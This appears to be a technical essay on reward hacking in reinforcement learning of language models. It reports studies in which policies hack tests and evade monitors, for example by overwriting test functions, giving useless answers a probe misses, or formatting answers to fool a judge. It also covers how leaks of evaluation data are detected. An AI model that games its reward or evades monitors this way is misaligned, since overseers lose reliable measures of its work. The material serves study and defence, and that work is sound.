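The probe penalty is based on the model's activations, while the hack rate is measured separately by the tests. The 0 per cent hack rate with the probe is therefore an independent finding, though it comes from a small number of runs. The team could check the probe against the tests because it had built the loophole and knew what a hack would look like.

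After an accidental leak, a team would often have only the flag to go on, and would chart how often it fires. The team couldn't tell from this chart whether a drop meant fewer hacks or a flag that missed more of them. Suppose half of all attempts are hacks and the flag catches 85 per cent of them, so it fires on 42.5 per cent of attempts. After some training, it fires on 5 per cent. If the flag still catches 85 per cent of hacks, only about 6 per cent of attempts are now hacks. If it now catches 10 per cent of them, half of all attempts are still hacks.

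### Ten runs instead of three

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) repeated the LeetCode experiment with ten runs per condition and 400 steps. The new results overturn some of the earlier findings.

Two simple penalties mostly failed. One used a probe trained on general examples of deception, and the other used a model grader, Qwen3 235B, that had classified 86 per cent of sample answers correctly before training. In most runs with either penalty, the model still hacked, and the resulting models solved far fewer problems than a model trained without the loophole.

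Simulated flags with an accuracy of 70 or 90 per cent did as well as these real flags or better, even where the real flag had been more accurate before training. This is probably because simulated errors are random, so the policy cannot learn which hacks will go unflagged. A real flag tends to miss the same kinds of hack each time. Those hacks get the same advantage as an honest solution, so training makes them more common and the flag less accurate.

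Luck may partly explain why the 2025 probe, by contrast, prevented all hacking, but that probe had also been trained on hacks from this same environment. When Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on such hacks, a penalty based on it again suppressed them. But the probe still deteriorated. In runs other than the three that had supplied its training examples, shifts in the policy's activations lowered the probe's score by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

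Some of the probe's loss of accuracy may come from the hacking itself, rather than from the penalty teaching the policy to fool the probe. A researcher who re-examined the models found a smaller shift when training used no probe, and argued that practising hacks changes how a model represents them, so that they no longer register as deceptive. If so, a probe used only for measurement would lose accuracy too.

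The longer runs also showed a weakness in filtering, which failed in four runs out of ten even with the perfect flag, although no full hack ever contributed to an update. As before, training on correct answers that replaced the test function made the model more likely to replace it, but with 400 steps this effect had twice as long to build up.

Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but made evasion more likely. Penalties at half the usual weight did not reduce hacking. With one kind of penalty at double weight, the policy in 40 per cent of runs learned to give useless answers because the probe did not flag them. A flag that leaks into the reward by accident could have either weight.

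Careful design reduced hacking in two more environments that Wong and colleagues built. In one, the policy could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and in the other, by filling biographies with invented facts. With a more capable grader, a lower threshold for flagging and easier tasks, hacking in the biographies fell by 86 percentage points, and hacking in the medical answers fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole. However, the biographies' average correctness score was 0.32, compared with 0.49 without the loophole. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method removed hacking completely without reducing performance.

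### When every label is correct

Filtering can backfire even if every remaining answer is honest. In another experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming tasks in which one of the visible tests was wrong. In the system prompt, they told the model to pass the tests even if this meant writing special cases for them, and it wrote special cases in 28 per cent of its answers. They kept only honest answers, which they checked with a model grader and by hand, and then trained the model to imitate these answers without the system prompt.

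On new tasks of the same kind, the trained model cheated more than the original, probably because of the reasoning text in its training examples. Half of these texts mentioned the test cases, and about a third stated an intention to pass them, even though the program that followed was honest. The labels were based only on the program, but the model also learned from the reasoning.

This experiment used imitation of a small, fixed set of examples rather than RL, and the effect depended on leaving out the system prompt. When the researchers kept the prompt, cheating fell. The effect also varied between models. GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the filtered answers, though still more than if the prompt had been kept. The researchers did not think this mechanism explains why deployed models hack, but the result suggests that the perfect filter's failure on LeetCode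 was not specific to one loophole. In both cases, the filter removed the behaviour it could detect and left something closely connected with it.

### Whether to train on a flag

Some researchers think a team with a good flag should use it as a penalty. In the LeetCode environment, every unmonitored run hacked, so keeping the flag out of the reward would have let the team measure the model's decline accurately but not prevent it. A penalty based on a perfectly accurate flag prevented the decline and improved the model's programming. Flags with errors can also help, provided the errors do not follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

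The argument against training on a flag is that doing so makes it unreliable as a check, and it may be the only independent one. Wong and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that penalising models based on their reasoning can make the reasoning less revealing without stopping the misbehaviour. On this view, the flag is more useful as an alarm. If it fires, the team can stop the run, then find and close the loophole, which removes the hack for good and keeps the flag reliable.

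That is the better course if the team can find the loophole and has the resources to start again. Otherwise, the choice depends on how else the team could detect the hack. Training on a flag for a known hack, such as replacing the test function, does little harm because anyone can run the real tests afterwards. Training on a general flag for suspicious behaviour is riskier, because such a flag is mainly useful for catching hacks that nobody has thought of, and there may be no other test for those.

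### One detector for training, another for measuring

An obvious compromise is to train on one detector and keep another for measurement. Wong and colleagues tested this with model graders. They took three runs in which Qwen3 235B had supplied the penalty and gave the answers to three graders not used in training.

| Grader | Loss of accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, used in training | 43% | not given |
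| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 19 to 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33% | 14 to 51% |
| GLM 5.1 | 30% | 12 to 48% |

The held-out graders lost at least two thirds as much accuracy as the one in the reward. They would have given a team somewhat better measurements, but not independent ones. The evidence comes from only three runs, and the paper warns that the graders or their instructions may have been too weak. All four graders also read the same answers with the same prompt, so an answer that misleads one may well mislead the rest, which made this a hard test for the compromise.

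When the penalty came from a probe on layer 22 of the model's 36 layers, activations shifted most at that layer and less at layer 18. The scores of probes on layers 9, 27 and 35 did not fall in this way, so a probe elsewhere in the model might still have been partly useful. But the policy had begun to avoid the penalty before its activations shifted, by using hacks that the probe had never recognised. Other probes trained on the same examples could easily miss those hacks too.

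The compromise therefore seems to need detectors that fail for different reasons. Running the real tests is a better check on a model grader than adding a second model grader with the same instructions, because a persuasive explanation cannot make a wrong program return the right output.

Teams may also be able to reduce hacking without a detector. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a method that leaves the reward unchanged and penalises the policy for drifting from the original model in how it processes the prompt. Across three tasks, the method kept hacking rates below 3 per cent, while ordinary training led to rates of up to 100 per cent. If it works more widely, teams could suppress some hacks and still keep their flags for measurement.

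## Held-out pass rates: how a measure loses its value once it is trained on

A behaviour flag catches only the kinds of cheating its monitor can recognise. A held-out pass rate can help detect a hack without a description of it, because a gap opens between the rewarded and held-out pass rates whether the policy exits early or fits the rewarded tests.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of errors in reward checks. In one study they cite, unit tests that accepted some wrong programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while held-out accuracy changed by only 0.20. Anyone who saw only the reward would have thought the policy had improved a lot.

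### Held-out tests in EvilGenie

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) tested how well such a gap identifies cheating. Their benchmark gives finished coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. The agent works in a folder with the problem, a solution template, a test file and a script that runs the tests, and it can edit all four. Before the agent starts, the researchers remove a random 30 per cent of the tests, up to ten, without telling it.

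The tests agreed with the problem statement for 145 of the problems, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, passed the visible tests on about 70 of these. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. Here, a heuristic is a program that works on many inputs without solving the problem, for example by always returning 0 for large inputs.

| Claude Code's solution | Passed all held-out tests | Failed at least one |
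|---|---|---|
| Honest | 61 | 2 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 |
| Hack | 0 | 1 |

The held-out tests therefore caught four of the seven shortcuts and wrongly flagged two other programs. Across the three agents in this part of the study, four legitimate programs passed the visible tests but not the held-out ones. Three were too slow and one missed an edge case. Each failed only one held-out test, so a more lenient threshold would have cleared them. Gabor and colleagues kept the strict threshold because agents often mix a general algorithm with hard-coded answers, and such a program can pass many of the held-out tests.

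Three heuristics escaped detection because the tests for their problem covered the possible inputs poorly. The held-out tests were a random sample of the same tests, so they had the same weakness. A random split catches a program that has memorised particular tests, but is much less likely to catch one that exploits a flaw in the whole set.

GPT-5, used as a grader, did better on these 145 problems. It raised one false alarm and missed no known hack, so the held-out tests added little. However, people reviewed only the flagged solutions and a sample of the others, and the benchmark contained few hacks. The agents also had not been trained against this grader, and graders can lose much of their accuracy when a policy is trained against them.

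### An exact measure in Countdown-Code

*EvilGenie* needed people to decide what counted as a hack, but *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training environment where a program can decide. The policy has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes the expression in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the test. The policy earns the main part of its reward if the test passes. A separate program checks the expression against the original numbers and target, and training never uses the result. An attempt is a hack if it passes the test but fails the separate check.

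The team trained eight models directly with RL, and two learned to hack. In a second experiment, the team first trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2 per cent of which were hacks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then started RL with almost no hacking and ended with hacks in 96 per cent of its answers. Its reward rose while its true accuracy collapsed, and the difference was visible only in the separate check.

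The researchers then gave the trained models problems from HumanEval, where no exact check exists, showing them up to three tests per problem and hiding the rest. Passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones does not prove hacking, because an ordinary bug can have the same result. They therefore used GPT-5-nano to flag only solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. For the same Qwen model, flagged solutions rose from 3 to 38 per cent of those that passed the visible tests. These percentages are approximate, because GPT-5-nano's labels agreed only moderately to substantially with those of human readers.

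A gap is therefore a reason to read the programs. It also does not show whether the policy is cheating or has overfitted to the rewarded tests without cheating, although a team would want to know about either.

### A measure that falls to zero

Suppose 300 of 1,000 rollouts are hacks and a held-out check catches 80 per cent of them. It flags 240 rollouts, or 24 per cent of the total. A team that knows the check's sensitivity from reading a sample by hand can divide 24 per cent by 0.8 to recover the true rate of 30 per cent.

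Now the result of the check leaks into the reward, and training removes the kinds of hack it catches. If honest programs replace them, 60 hacks remain in every 1,000 rollouts. The measured hack rate is 0 per cent while the true rate is 6 per cent, and dividing by the check's original sensitivity of 0.8 still gives zero. The check is unchanged, but its sensitivity has fallen to zero because it cannot detect any of the remaining hacks.

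In this example the policy has improved a great deal, from 30 per cent hacks to 6. The team has lost the ability to find that out, because other outcomes give the same result:

| What training does | True hacking rate | Rate the check reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 24% |
| Halves every kind of hack | 15% | 12% |
| Replaces caught hacks with honest programs | 6% | 0% |
| Removes caught hacks, and all other behaviour grows in proportion | 7.9% | 0% |
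| Replaces caught hacks with missed ones | 30% | 0% |

The second row shows what a team hopes for when it closes a loophole and keeps the check out of the reward. The check still catches 80 per cent of hacks, so the measured hack rate falls in proportion to the true rate. In the last three rows, the true rate ranges from 6 to 30 per cent, but the measured rate is zero in each.

Writing more tests of the same sort would not separate these rows, since new tests would miss the same hacks.

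As with behaviour flags, missed hacks spread most when the policy can produce them reliably. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the policy's accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. When another trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it. A faulty test gives the same wrong result every time it runs, so the policy can learn to rely on it.

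An exact measure would remain accurate even if it leaked into the reward. If the reward in *Countdown-Code* included the separate check, a policy could raise its score only by solving the puzzles, and the check would still accurately measure whether it had solved them. But few tasks have such a check, and when one exists, developers would usually use it as the reward from the start.

A measure can lose its value even if it is kept out of the reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a strong one. As a policy improves, its mistakes become subtler, and a check that worked on early rollouts may miss them.

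### Choosing the best of twenty checkpoints

During training, teams save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and often release the one with the best held-out score. Even without hacking, this weakens the measure, because the best score may be partly due to chance.

Suppose 20 checkpoints would each solve 50 per cent of all possible tasks, and a team scores each one on 200 held-out tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The highest score will therefore average about 56.6 per cent, which is 6.6 points too high.

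In practice the overstatement is smaller, because checkpoints from one run resemble each other and the team scores them on the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks raises all 20 scores and doesn't affect which checkpoint ranks first. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the expected overstatement is 3.3 points.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a general limit on this kind of error. If σ describes the noise in each score, then

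|average overstatement| ≤ σ √(2I),

where I is the mutual information between the choice and the scores. This quantity measures how much one would learn about the noise in the scores by being told which checkpoint the team chose. When the scores alone determine the choice and all 20 checkpoints are equally likely to win, I is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0. The limit is then 8.7 points, somewhat above the actual 6.6.

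Under this formula, I and the average error are both zero if the team picks a checkpoint before looking at the scores, uses one half of the tasks to choose and the other half to report, or chooses by some other statistic that is independent of the noise in the held-out scores. If one checkpoint is far better than the rest, noise rarely changes the choice, so I is small. Russo and Zou also recommend adding randomness to the choice. Picking at random among the best five of the 20 checkpoints lowers the limit to 5.9 points and the actual overstatement to about 4.3, but the team will sometimes miss the best one.

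The limit covers only chance in which tasks were drawn. It applies to the difference between a score and what the same measure would give on new tasks, so a hack that passes the tests will also pass them on new tasks.

### Asking the same held-out set many questions

A single choice among 20 is a mild form of reuse. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists other forms, including tuning settings, selecting a model's inputs and deciding when to stop. In each, one result influences what the team tries next, so errors can build up.

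They show how quickly this happens, using data that contain nothing to learn. Each example has 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier can be expected to be right more than half the time. An analyst has 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 held out. She keeps only attributes that correlate noticeably with the label, and in the same direction, in both sets. She then lets the 500 strongest vote on the label. This classifier is more than 63 per cent accurate on the held-out set but right only half the time on fresh data, even though the analyst used the held-out set only to choose attributes and never fitted anything to it directly.

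The remedy that Dwork and colleagues propose is an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the held-out set.

1. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The algorithm computes it on both the training set and the held-out set.
3. If the two values differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training value. The analyst learns only that the values agree.
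4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out value with random noise added, and subtracts one from a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 0.04, this kept the analyst in the experiment from drawing a false conclusion. In a second experiment, with 20 informative attributes, she still found a good classifier. The budget limits how many times the held-out set can reveal overfitting, and questions that reveal no overfitting use very little of it.

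The formal guarantee requires far more than 200 tasks. About 330 tasks would be enough to answer all of a team's questions to within 10 points with 95 per cent confidence if the team chose 20 questions in advance. If each question may depend on earlier answers, the constants in the Thresholdout proof require about 1.1 million tasks, even with the smallest possible budget. The experiment used much looser settings than the proof, and Dwork and colleagues say the proof's values are not meant for direct use. Post-training teams will probably find it more useful to follow the principle of revealing as little as possible and counting each time the held-out set exposes a problem.

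### Why a reward wears a measure out faster

Putting held-out results into the reward is also a form of reuse, but on a much larger scale. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints conveys at most 3.0 nats of information about the scores (nats are the units in Russo and Zou's formula). A run with 256 rollouts per step and 200 steps, like the first LeetCode experiments, produces 51,200 rollouts. If the reward includes each rollout's pass rate on 20 held-out tests, each rollout can convey up to 3.04 nats, the natural logarithm of the 21 possible values. The total could reach about 156,000 nats.

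The real figure would be much lower, because most of these results are predictable from earlier ones. But with 200 tasks and a true rate of 50 per cent, the limit reaches 50 points, the largest overstatement possible, once I reaches 100. About 33 rollouts could convey that much information. Beyond this point, the formula can't rule out a large error, though the error may still be small.

Selection can also only favor a hack that already exists, while a reward can create one. A team that selects a checkpoint picks from 20 policies that training shaped by other means, and one of them may win because it happens to use a hack that the held-out tests miss. When the held-out pass rate is the reward, training reinforces any attempt that happens to exploit a weakness in the tests, so the policy can learn a hack that none of the 20 had.

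A team that chooses among checkpoints by held-out pass rate should expect the chosen checkpoint's score to be a few points too high. The team can estimate this error and correct for it, but it has no comparable correction if it trains on the pass rate.

### Curricula and filters

Some methods fall between these extremes, using held-out results to decide what the policy trains on. For instance, a curriculum might give the policy more practice on the kinds of tasks where its held-out pass rate is low. Like the filters on flagged answers, this changes no reward but still makes the pass rate an input to training.

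Choosing curriculum tasks by their held-out pass rates usually does modest damage, because dropping or repeating a whole task treats all attempts at it alike and never favours an attempt for passing held-out tests. However, it makes progress on the chosen tasks hard to judge. Suppose a policy solves each of 400 tasks 60 per cent of the time, and the team tries each one 20 times. By chance, the 40 tasks with the lowest pass rates will average about 41 per cent. If the team adds those tasks to the curriculum and measures them again, their average will return to about 60 per cent even if training had no effect, which looks like a gain of 19 points.

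A filter that removes single attempts is closer to a reward, because the held-out tests then affect the update attempt by attempt. In an earlier group of four attempts at the median task, an honest program (held-out pass rate 0.8) and two hacks (0 and 0.2) passed the visible tests, and another honest program (0.6) failed them. If a filter drops every attempt with a held-out pass rate below 0.5, it removes both hacks and leaves rewards of 1 and 0. The advantage of the honest program that passed rises from 0.58 to 1.

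Filtering can also happen once, before RL begins. Khalifa and colleagues used their exact check to remove every hack from the o4-mini solutions. The model trained to imitate the remaining solutions hardly hacked at all during RL, and its true accuracy reached about 78 per cent, the highest of any method they tried. Because the check was exact, it remained valid for evaluation after being used as a filter.

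The original data contained about 187 hacks, so a less reliable check that caught only 80 per cent would have left about 37, all of the kinds it misses. The experiments do not show whether so few would be enough to start the hacking again, but if they were, the same check would not detect the new hacking.

### When reward and evaluation share a judge

Holding out tasks doesn't help if the same faulty scoring method is used for both the training and held-out tasks. Sharing a method is tempting because reward models and evaluation metrics are so similar. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) observes that both take a text and return a score for its quality. Researchers have long used evaluation metrics as rewards. Some early translation and summarisation systems were trained on metrics that counted words shared with a reference text, and they learned to write clumsy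 sentences that scored well.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) reports an accident in one of 16 training runs. The run trained Qwen3-4B on questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with GPT-4o comparing each answer with the reference. GPT-4o also scored the evaluation on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that never appeared in training. The policy scored roughly 5 per cent on SimpleQA for about 400 steps, then rose to about 95 per cent within a few hundred more.

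The policy had not learned the facts. Su checked a fixed sample of 150 answers from the end of training. GPT-4o marked 31.3 per cent of them correct, six times the share before training, but only 6.7 per cent of all the answers contained the reference answer or its main words, down from 8.0 per cent before training. Of the answers GPT-4o marked correct, 85 per cent contained neither. Su's summary gives the 6.7 per cent as a share of the answers marked correct, but the table shows that it is a share of all answers. Su doesn't explain why this sample scored so far below the 95 per cent on the training chart.

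The policy had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context". Repeating the grading five times gave nearly the same score, so the error was systematic and averaging would not have revealed it.

To test whether formatting alone raised the judge's scores, Su had GPT-4o reformat answers from other models without changing their content. The untrained model's SimpleQA score rose from 5.3 to 17.3 per cent, and to 20.0 per cent when GPT-5 did the reformatting. This supports the explanation, but a reformatting model might also add correct facts, and a stronger one would do so more often. Counting the reference answers again after reformatting would have shown whether this happened.

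Su then switched to a much shorter grading prompt and has not seen the problem since. But Su still uses the same prompt for both training and evaluation, so another shared error could again raise both scores.

Shared grading code can cause the same problem. To grade a mathematics answer, a program must extract the final number from the policy's text, and small projects often use one extraction rule for both reward and evaluation. One researcher tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, using a lenient rule that accepts an answer if the right number appears anywhere in the text. Under that rule, training raised accuracy by 12 points, from 37.7 to 49.8 per cent. Under a stricter rule that reads only the last number, the gain was 8 points.

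When the same researcher rewarded only the correct format, format scores rose from 44 to 100 per cent and accuracy fell from 23 to 2.5 per cent. Every result comes from a single run with one random seed. The drop in accuracy is still large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences are less certain.

### A separate panel of judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues used separate graders for training and evaluation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a model grader decided which criteria the answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A panel of three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same rubrics, but their judgements were never used in the reward.

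Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and counted those that all three panel judges rejected.

| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker grader, most of the apparent progress on medical questions was false by the end of training. Yet the reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint in every run. On HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A team that chose its checkpoint by the reward would have released a worse model than an earlier checkpoint.

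Mahmoud and colleagues also found a sign of when to stop training that doesn't require a judge. They showed the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how likely the same policy would have been to write them without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

The panel was separate from the grader but used the same rubric as the reward. With the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model covered more of the rubric's points, but its answers were less accurate, concise and relevant. A larger panel using the same rubric would probably have missed these declines.

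Additional judges may provide less independent information than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges provide about as much information as two independent votes. In the rubric experiments, the weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions. For example, both credited answers that met only half of a criterion.

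## Tests that reveal a leak

Every training curve can look normal despite a leak, so a team has to test the scoring code itself. The most convincing test is to change an evaluation-only field and check whether the reward changes. Weaker tests check only whether the code reads the field or whether the field predicts the reward, but they sometimes catch leaks the first test misses.

### Changing the field

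The perturbation test applies the definition of a leak to actual rollouts. It computes the reward, changes one evaluation-only field, keeps everything else the same, and computes the reward again. For the median task, it might look like this:

```python
# Illustrative
REPLACEMENTS = {
    "held_out_pass_rate": [k / 20 for k in range(21)],
    "behaviour_flag": [0, 1],
    "difficulty": [0.0, 0.5, 1.0],
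}

def perturbation_test(records, reward):
    for record in records:
        baseline = reward(deepcopy(record))
        for field, values in REPLACEMENTS.items():
            for value in values:
                changed = deepcopy(record)
                changed[field] = value
                if reward(changed) != baseline:
                    print("leak:", field, value)
```

Twenty held-out tests allow only 21 pass rates, so the leak test tries them all. Each call to the reward function gets a fresh copy of the record, because the function can write to it and one call could otherwise affect the next. If the reward function subtracts half the behaviour flag, the leak test prints the flag's name. When the scoring code is deterministic, a single difference in reward between these calls proves a leak.

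A clean result proves much less. Consider this reward function:

```python
# Illustrative
def reward(record):
    hidden = run_tests(record["program"], record["hidden_tests"])
    held_out = record.get("held_out_pass_rate") or hidden
    score = min(hidden, held_out)
    if record["timed_out"]:
        score -= 0.5 * record["behaviour_flag"]
    return score
```

Suppose a developer tests whether a reward function uses the held-out pass rate. The developer starts with a handmade record that lacks this field, which gives a reward of 0.9, then tries setting the field to only 0 and 1. The reward stays at 0.9 both times. When the value is 0, Python's `or` treats it as missing and falls back on the hidden pass rate. When the value is 1, `min` picks the smaller number. In training, the record holds a real held-out pass rate of 0.6, and the reward is 0.6. Testing with real records or more values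 would have exposed the leak.

The second leak is in a branch that rarely runs, because the flag matters only when a program times out. If one rollout in 500 times out, a random sample of 200 has about a 67 per cent chance of containing no timeouts. A coverage tool, which lists the lines of code that a test has run, will show that the test missed that branch, and the developer can then write a record with a timeout to cover it.

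A count of clean results should include only the cases that could have failed. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule when testing rewards for agents that search for passages and cite them. The test edits one part of a logged attempt, for instance by replacing a citation with one to a passage the agent never retrieved, and recomputes the reward. Because this is a test for hacks, the edit should lower the reward, whereas in a test for leaks the reward should stay the same. For one version of the reward, none of the edits succeeded as a hack on 593 eligible questions. Instead of reporting a risk of zero, the paper gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/593), or 0.5 per cent.

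Constructing test cases helps because some reward checks rarely fire in ordinary rollouts. One team's check for unretrieved citations fired in only 18 of 58,368 attempts during later training. A team that waited for such a case to turn up in a sample of rollouts would probably never test that part of the reward.

Overwriting a recorded value also fails to reveal a leak that starts earlier in the pipeline. The reward code may run the held-out tests itself, or an earlier script may have averaged their result into a field called "quality". In both cases the team should replace the twenty held-out tests with tests that always fail, then rerun everything that follows. In the running example, "quality" would drop from 0.75 to 0.45. Comparing the final advantages as well as the rewards also tests for leaks through filters, which can drop an attempt from the update without changing its reward.

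### Deleting the field

The deletion test removes an evaluation-only field and runs the scoring code without it. If the code stops with an error about a missing entry, it tried to read that field. The test takes a few minutes, needs no replacement values, and can remove every evaluation-only field at once.

An error shows only that the code reads the field, not that the field affects the reward, since a logging line inside the reward function would also fail. More seriously, code that supplies a default will keep running when the field is missing. In the reward function above, deleting the held-out pass rate causes no error, because `record.get` returns `None` and the next step replaces it with the hidden pass rate. A reward function that catches all errors and returns 0 would also appear to work.

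The test should therefore compare rewards as well as check for errors. The helper function that multiplied the reward by one plus the difficulty estimate still runs without that estimate, but the reward falls from 1.17 to 0.9. Comparing rewards makes deletion a perturbation test that replaces the field's value with nothing.

### Planting a sentinel

A sentinel is an object that raises an error as soon as any code compares it, calculates with it or turns it into text. The tester replaces the evaluation-only value with a sentinel and runs the scoring code. This catches some leaks that perturbation misses, because the tester doesn't have to guess which values matter. In the reward function above, the `or` has to check whether the held-out pass rate counts as true, so the sentinel raises an error. It raises no error if it is passed in through a catch-all argument that the function never uses.

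Like the deletion test, a sentinel detects whether the reward function uses a value, not whether the value influences the reward, and it misses any use in a branch that never runs. It can also miss a use in code that checks types. The line that summed every number in a dictionary first checked whether each value was a number, so it would skip an ordinary sentinel, and the test would pass while the real held-out pass rate continued to leak. A sentinel built as a special type of number would get through the check and raise an error during the addition. It should also write to a log before raising the error, in case the reward function catches the error and continues.

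For a model grader, a random string works better than an error. The tester stores a string such as "zq7f-41xk" in each evaluation-only field and searches for it in the text that the grader receives. If it appears, the prompt builder is exposing the field. The test takes a single run and is unaffected by randomness in the grader's scores.

### Predicting the reward from metadata

In the metadata-only test, a team fits a simple statistical model that predicts the reward from the evaluation-only fields, without using the policy's answer, and checks its predictions on tasks not used to fit it. The test needs only logs, so a team can apply it to an old run whose code no longer works, but the logs have to be detailed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from RL post-training, recommends storing every rollout in full, with each component of the reward and the behaviour flags.

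Evaluation-only information often predicts the reward even when it hasn't leaked into the reward function. If the policy solves 90 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones, the difficulty estimate alone predicts the outcome correctly 90 per cent of the time. Subtracting each task's average reward removes this effect, because the estimate is the same for every attempt at a task. The held-out pass rate will still predict the reward after this subtraction, because better programs pass more of both the held-out tests and the tests used to compute the reward.

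The test is much more precise when the team knows what the reward should be. In the median task, the reward should equal the hidden pass rate, so subtracting the pass rate from the reward should leave zero for every rollout. If a leak subtracts half the flag's value from the reward, the difference is −0.5 for every flagged rollout and 0 for the rest. A model grader has no such formula, so a held-out pass rate might predict its score either because the pass rate was in its input or because it gave good programs high scores.

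The test can also miss real leaks, especially those that affect few rollouts. It is best used to choose which fields and tasks to perturb first.

### Redacted and empty transcripts

*Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) describes similar checks for a model judge used in automated red teaming. An auditor model tries to draw a bad behaviour out of a target model, and the judge scores how far the auditor succeeded. These scores also train probes that guide the search, so a judge that reacts to the wrong information would make the probes less accurate too. The system's prompts contain the name of the behaviour, scenario identifiers, and the auditor's instructions. A judge might give a high score because a conversation is about blackmail, even though the target model did nothing wrong.

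The redaction check is a perturbation test for text. The judge scores a sample of transcripts twice, once unchanged and once with this metadata removed or replaced by neutral placeholders. A large disagreement suggests that the judge relies on the metadata. The redacted version should keep the name of the behaviour to look for, which the published prompt includes. In the terms used for rewards, that name is a scoring field. The judge needs it, so removing it would change the scores for a legitimate reason.

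The metadata-only check gives the judge the system prompt and the scenario, but none of the target model's replies. The score should be at the bottom of the scale, and difficulty cannot excuse a high one, because there is no behaviour to judge. A team could test its code grader the same way, by giving it a rollout's metadata with an empty program. However, the grader may give an empty program 0 regardless of the metadata, and still let a held-out pass rate influence its score for a real one.

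Jao and Lampinen require both checks before they trust an experiment's scores, but they set no numerical thresholds and report no results from the checks. Another of their experiments suggests the concern is realistic. Probes trained on examples produced with different system prompts scored 0.94 on similar examples, where 0.5 is chance, but averaged 0.43 on examples made in other ways. The probes had apparently learned to recognise response length.

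### Graders whose scores vary

A grader may give different scores to the same input, so a change in score after a perturbation doesn't by itself prove a leak. The team first has to measure the noise floor by having the grader score some unaltered records twice and checking how much the scores differ.

Setting the grader's temperature to zero, which makes its choice of words less random, lowers this floor but doesn't remove it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), doing so cut the rate at which verdicts flipped between readings from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on identical inputs with the temperature at zero and the model version fixed. Flip rates still ranged from 0.13 to 9.7 per cent across judges and benchmarks, so each team has to measure its own grader.

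Scoring the same rollout twice, changing only the leaked field, makes a small effect easier to detect because differences in program quality cancel out. The team can include the field in one copy and remove it from the other, or set the held-out pass rate to 0.95 in one and 0.2 in the other, and then analyse the differences in score. Two distant values work better than random replacements, which would raise some scores and lower others.

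Suppose the grader passes or fails each program, and the change of label shifts its pass rate by one percentage point. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the team needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / 0.01²

comparisons, where v is the variance of a single difference. This is a simple form of the sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). For paired verdicts, v is roughly the share of pairs that disagree, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, because pairs with the same verdict carry no information about which version does better.

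| Design | v | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different rollouts in each group, half of which pass | 0.50 | 39,200 per group |
| Same rollouts, 10% of pairs disagree | 0.10 | 7,840 |
| Same rollouts, 5% of pairs disagree | 0.05 | 3,920 |

With deterministic code, a single difference within a pair is enough to show a leak. If a leak affects 1 per cent of rollouts, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one difference.

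Published tests of this type are often too small to detect a 1 per cent effect. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for hidden biases in language models by changing one attribute of an input, and its final stage uses between 766 and 2,500 pairs of inputs. The biases it detected ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and the confidence intervals for a third of them included zero.

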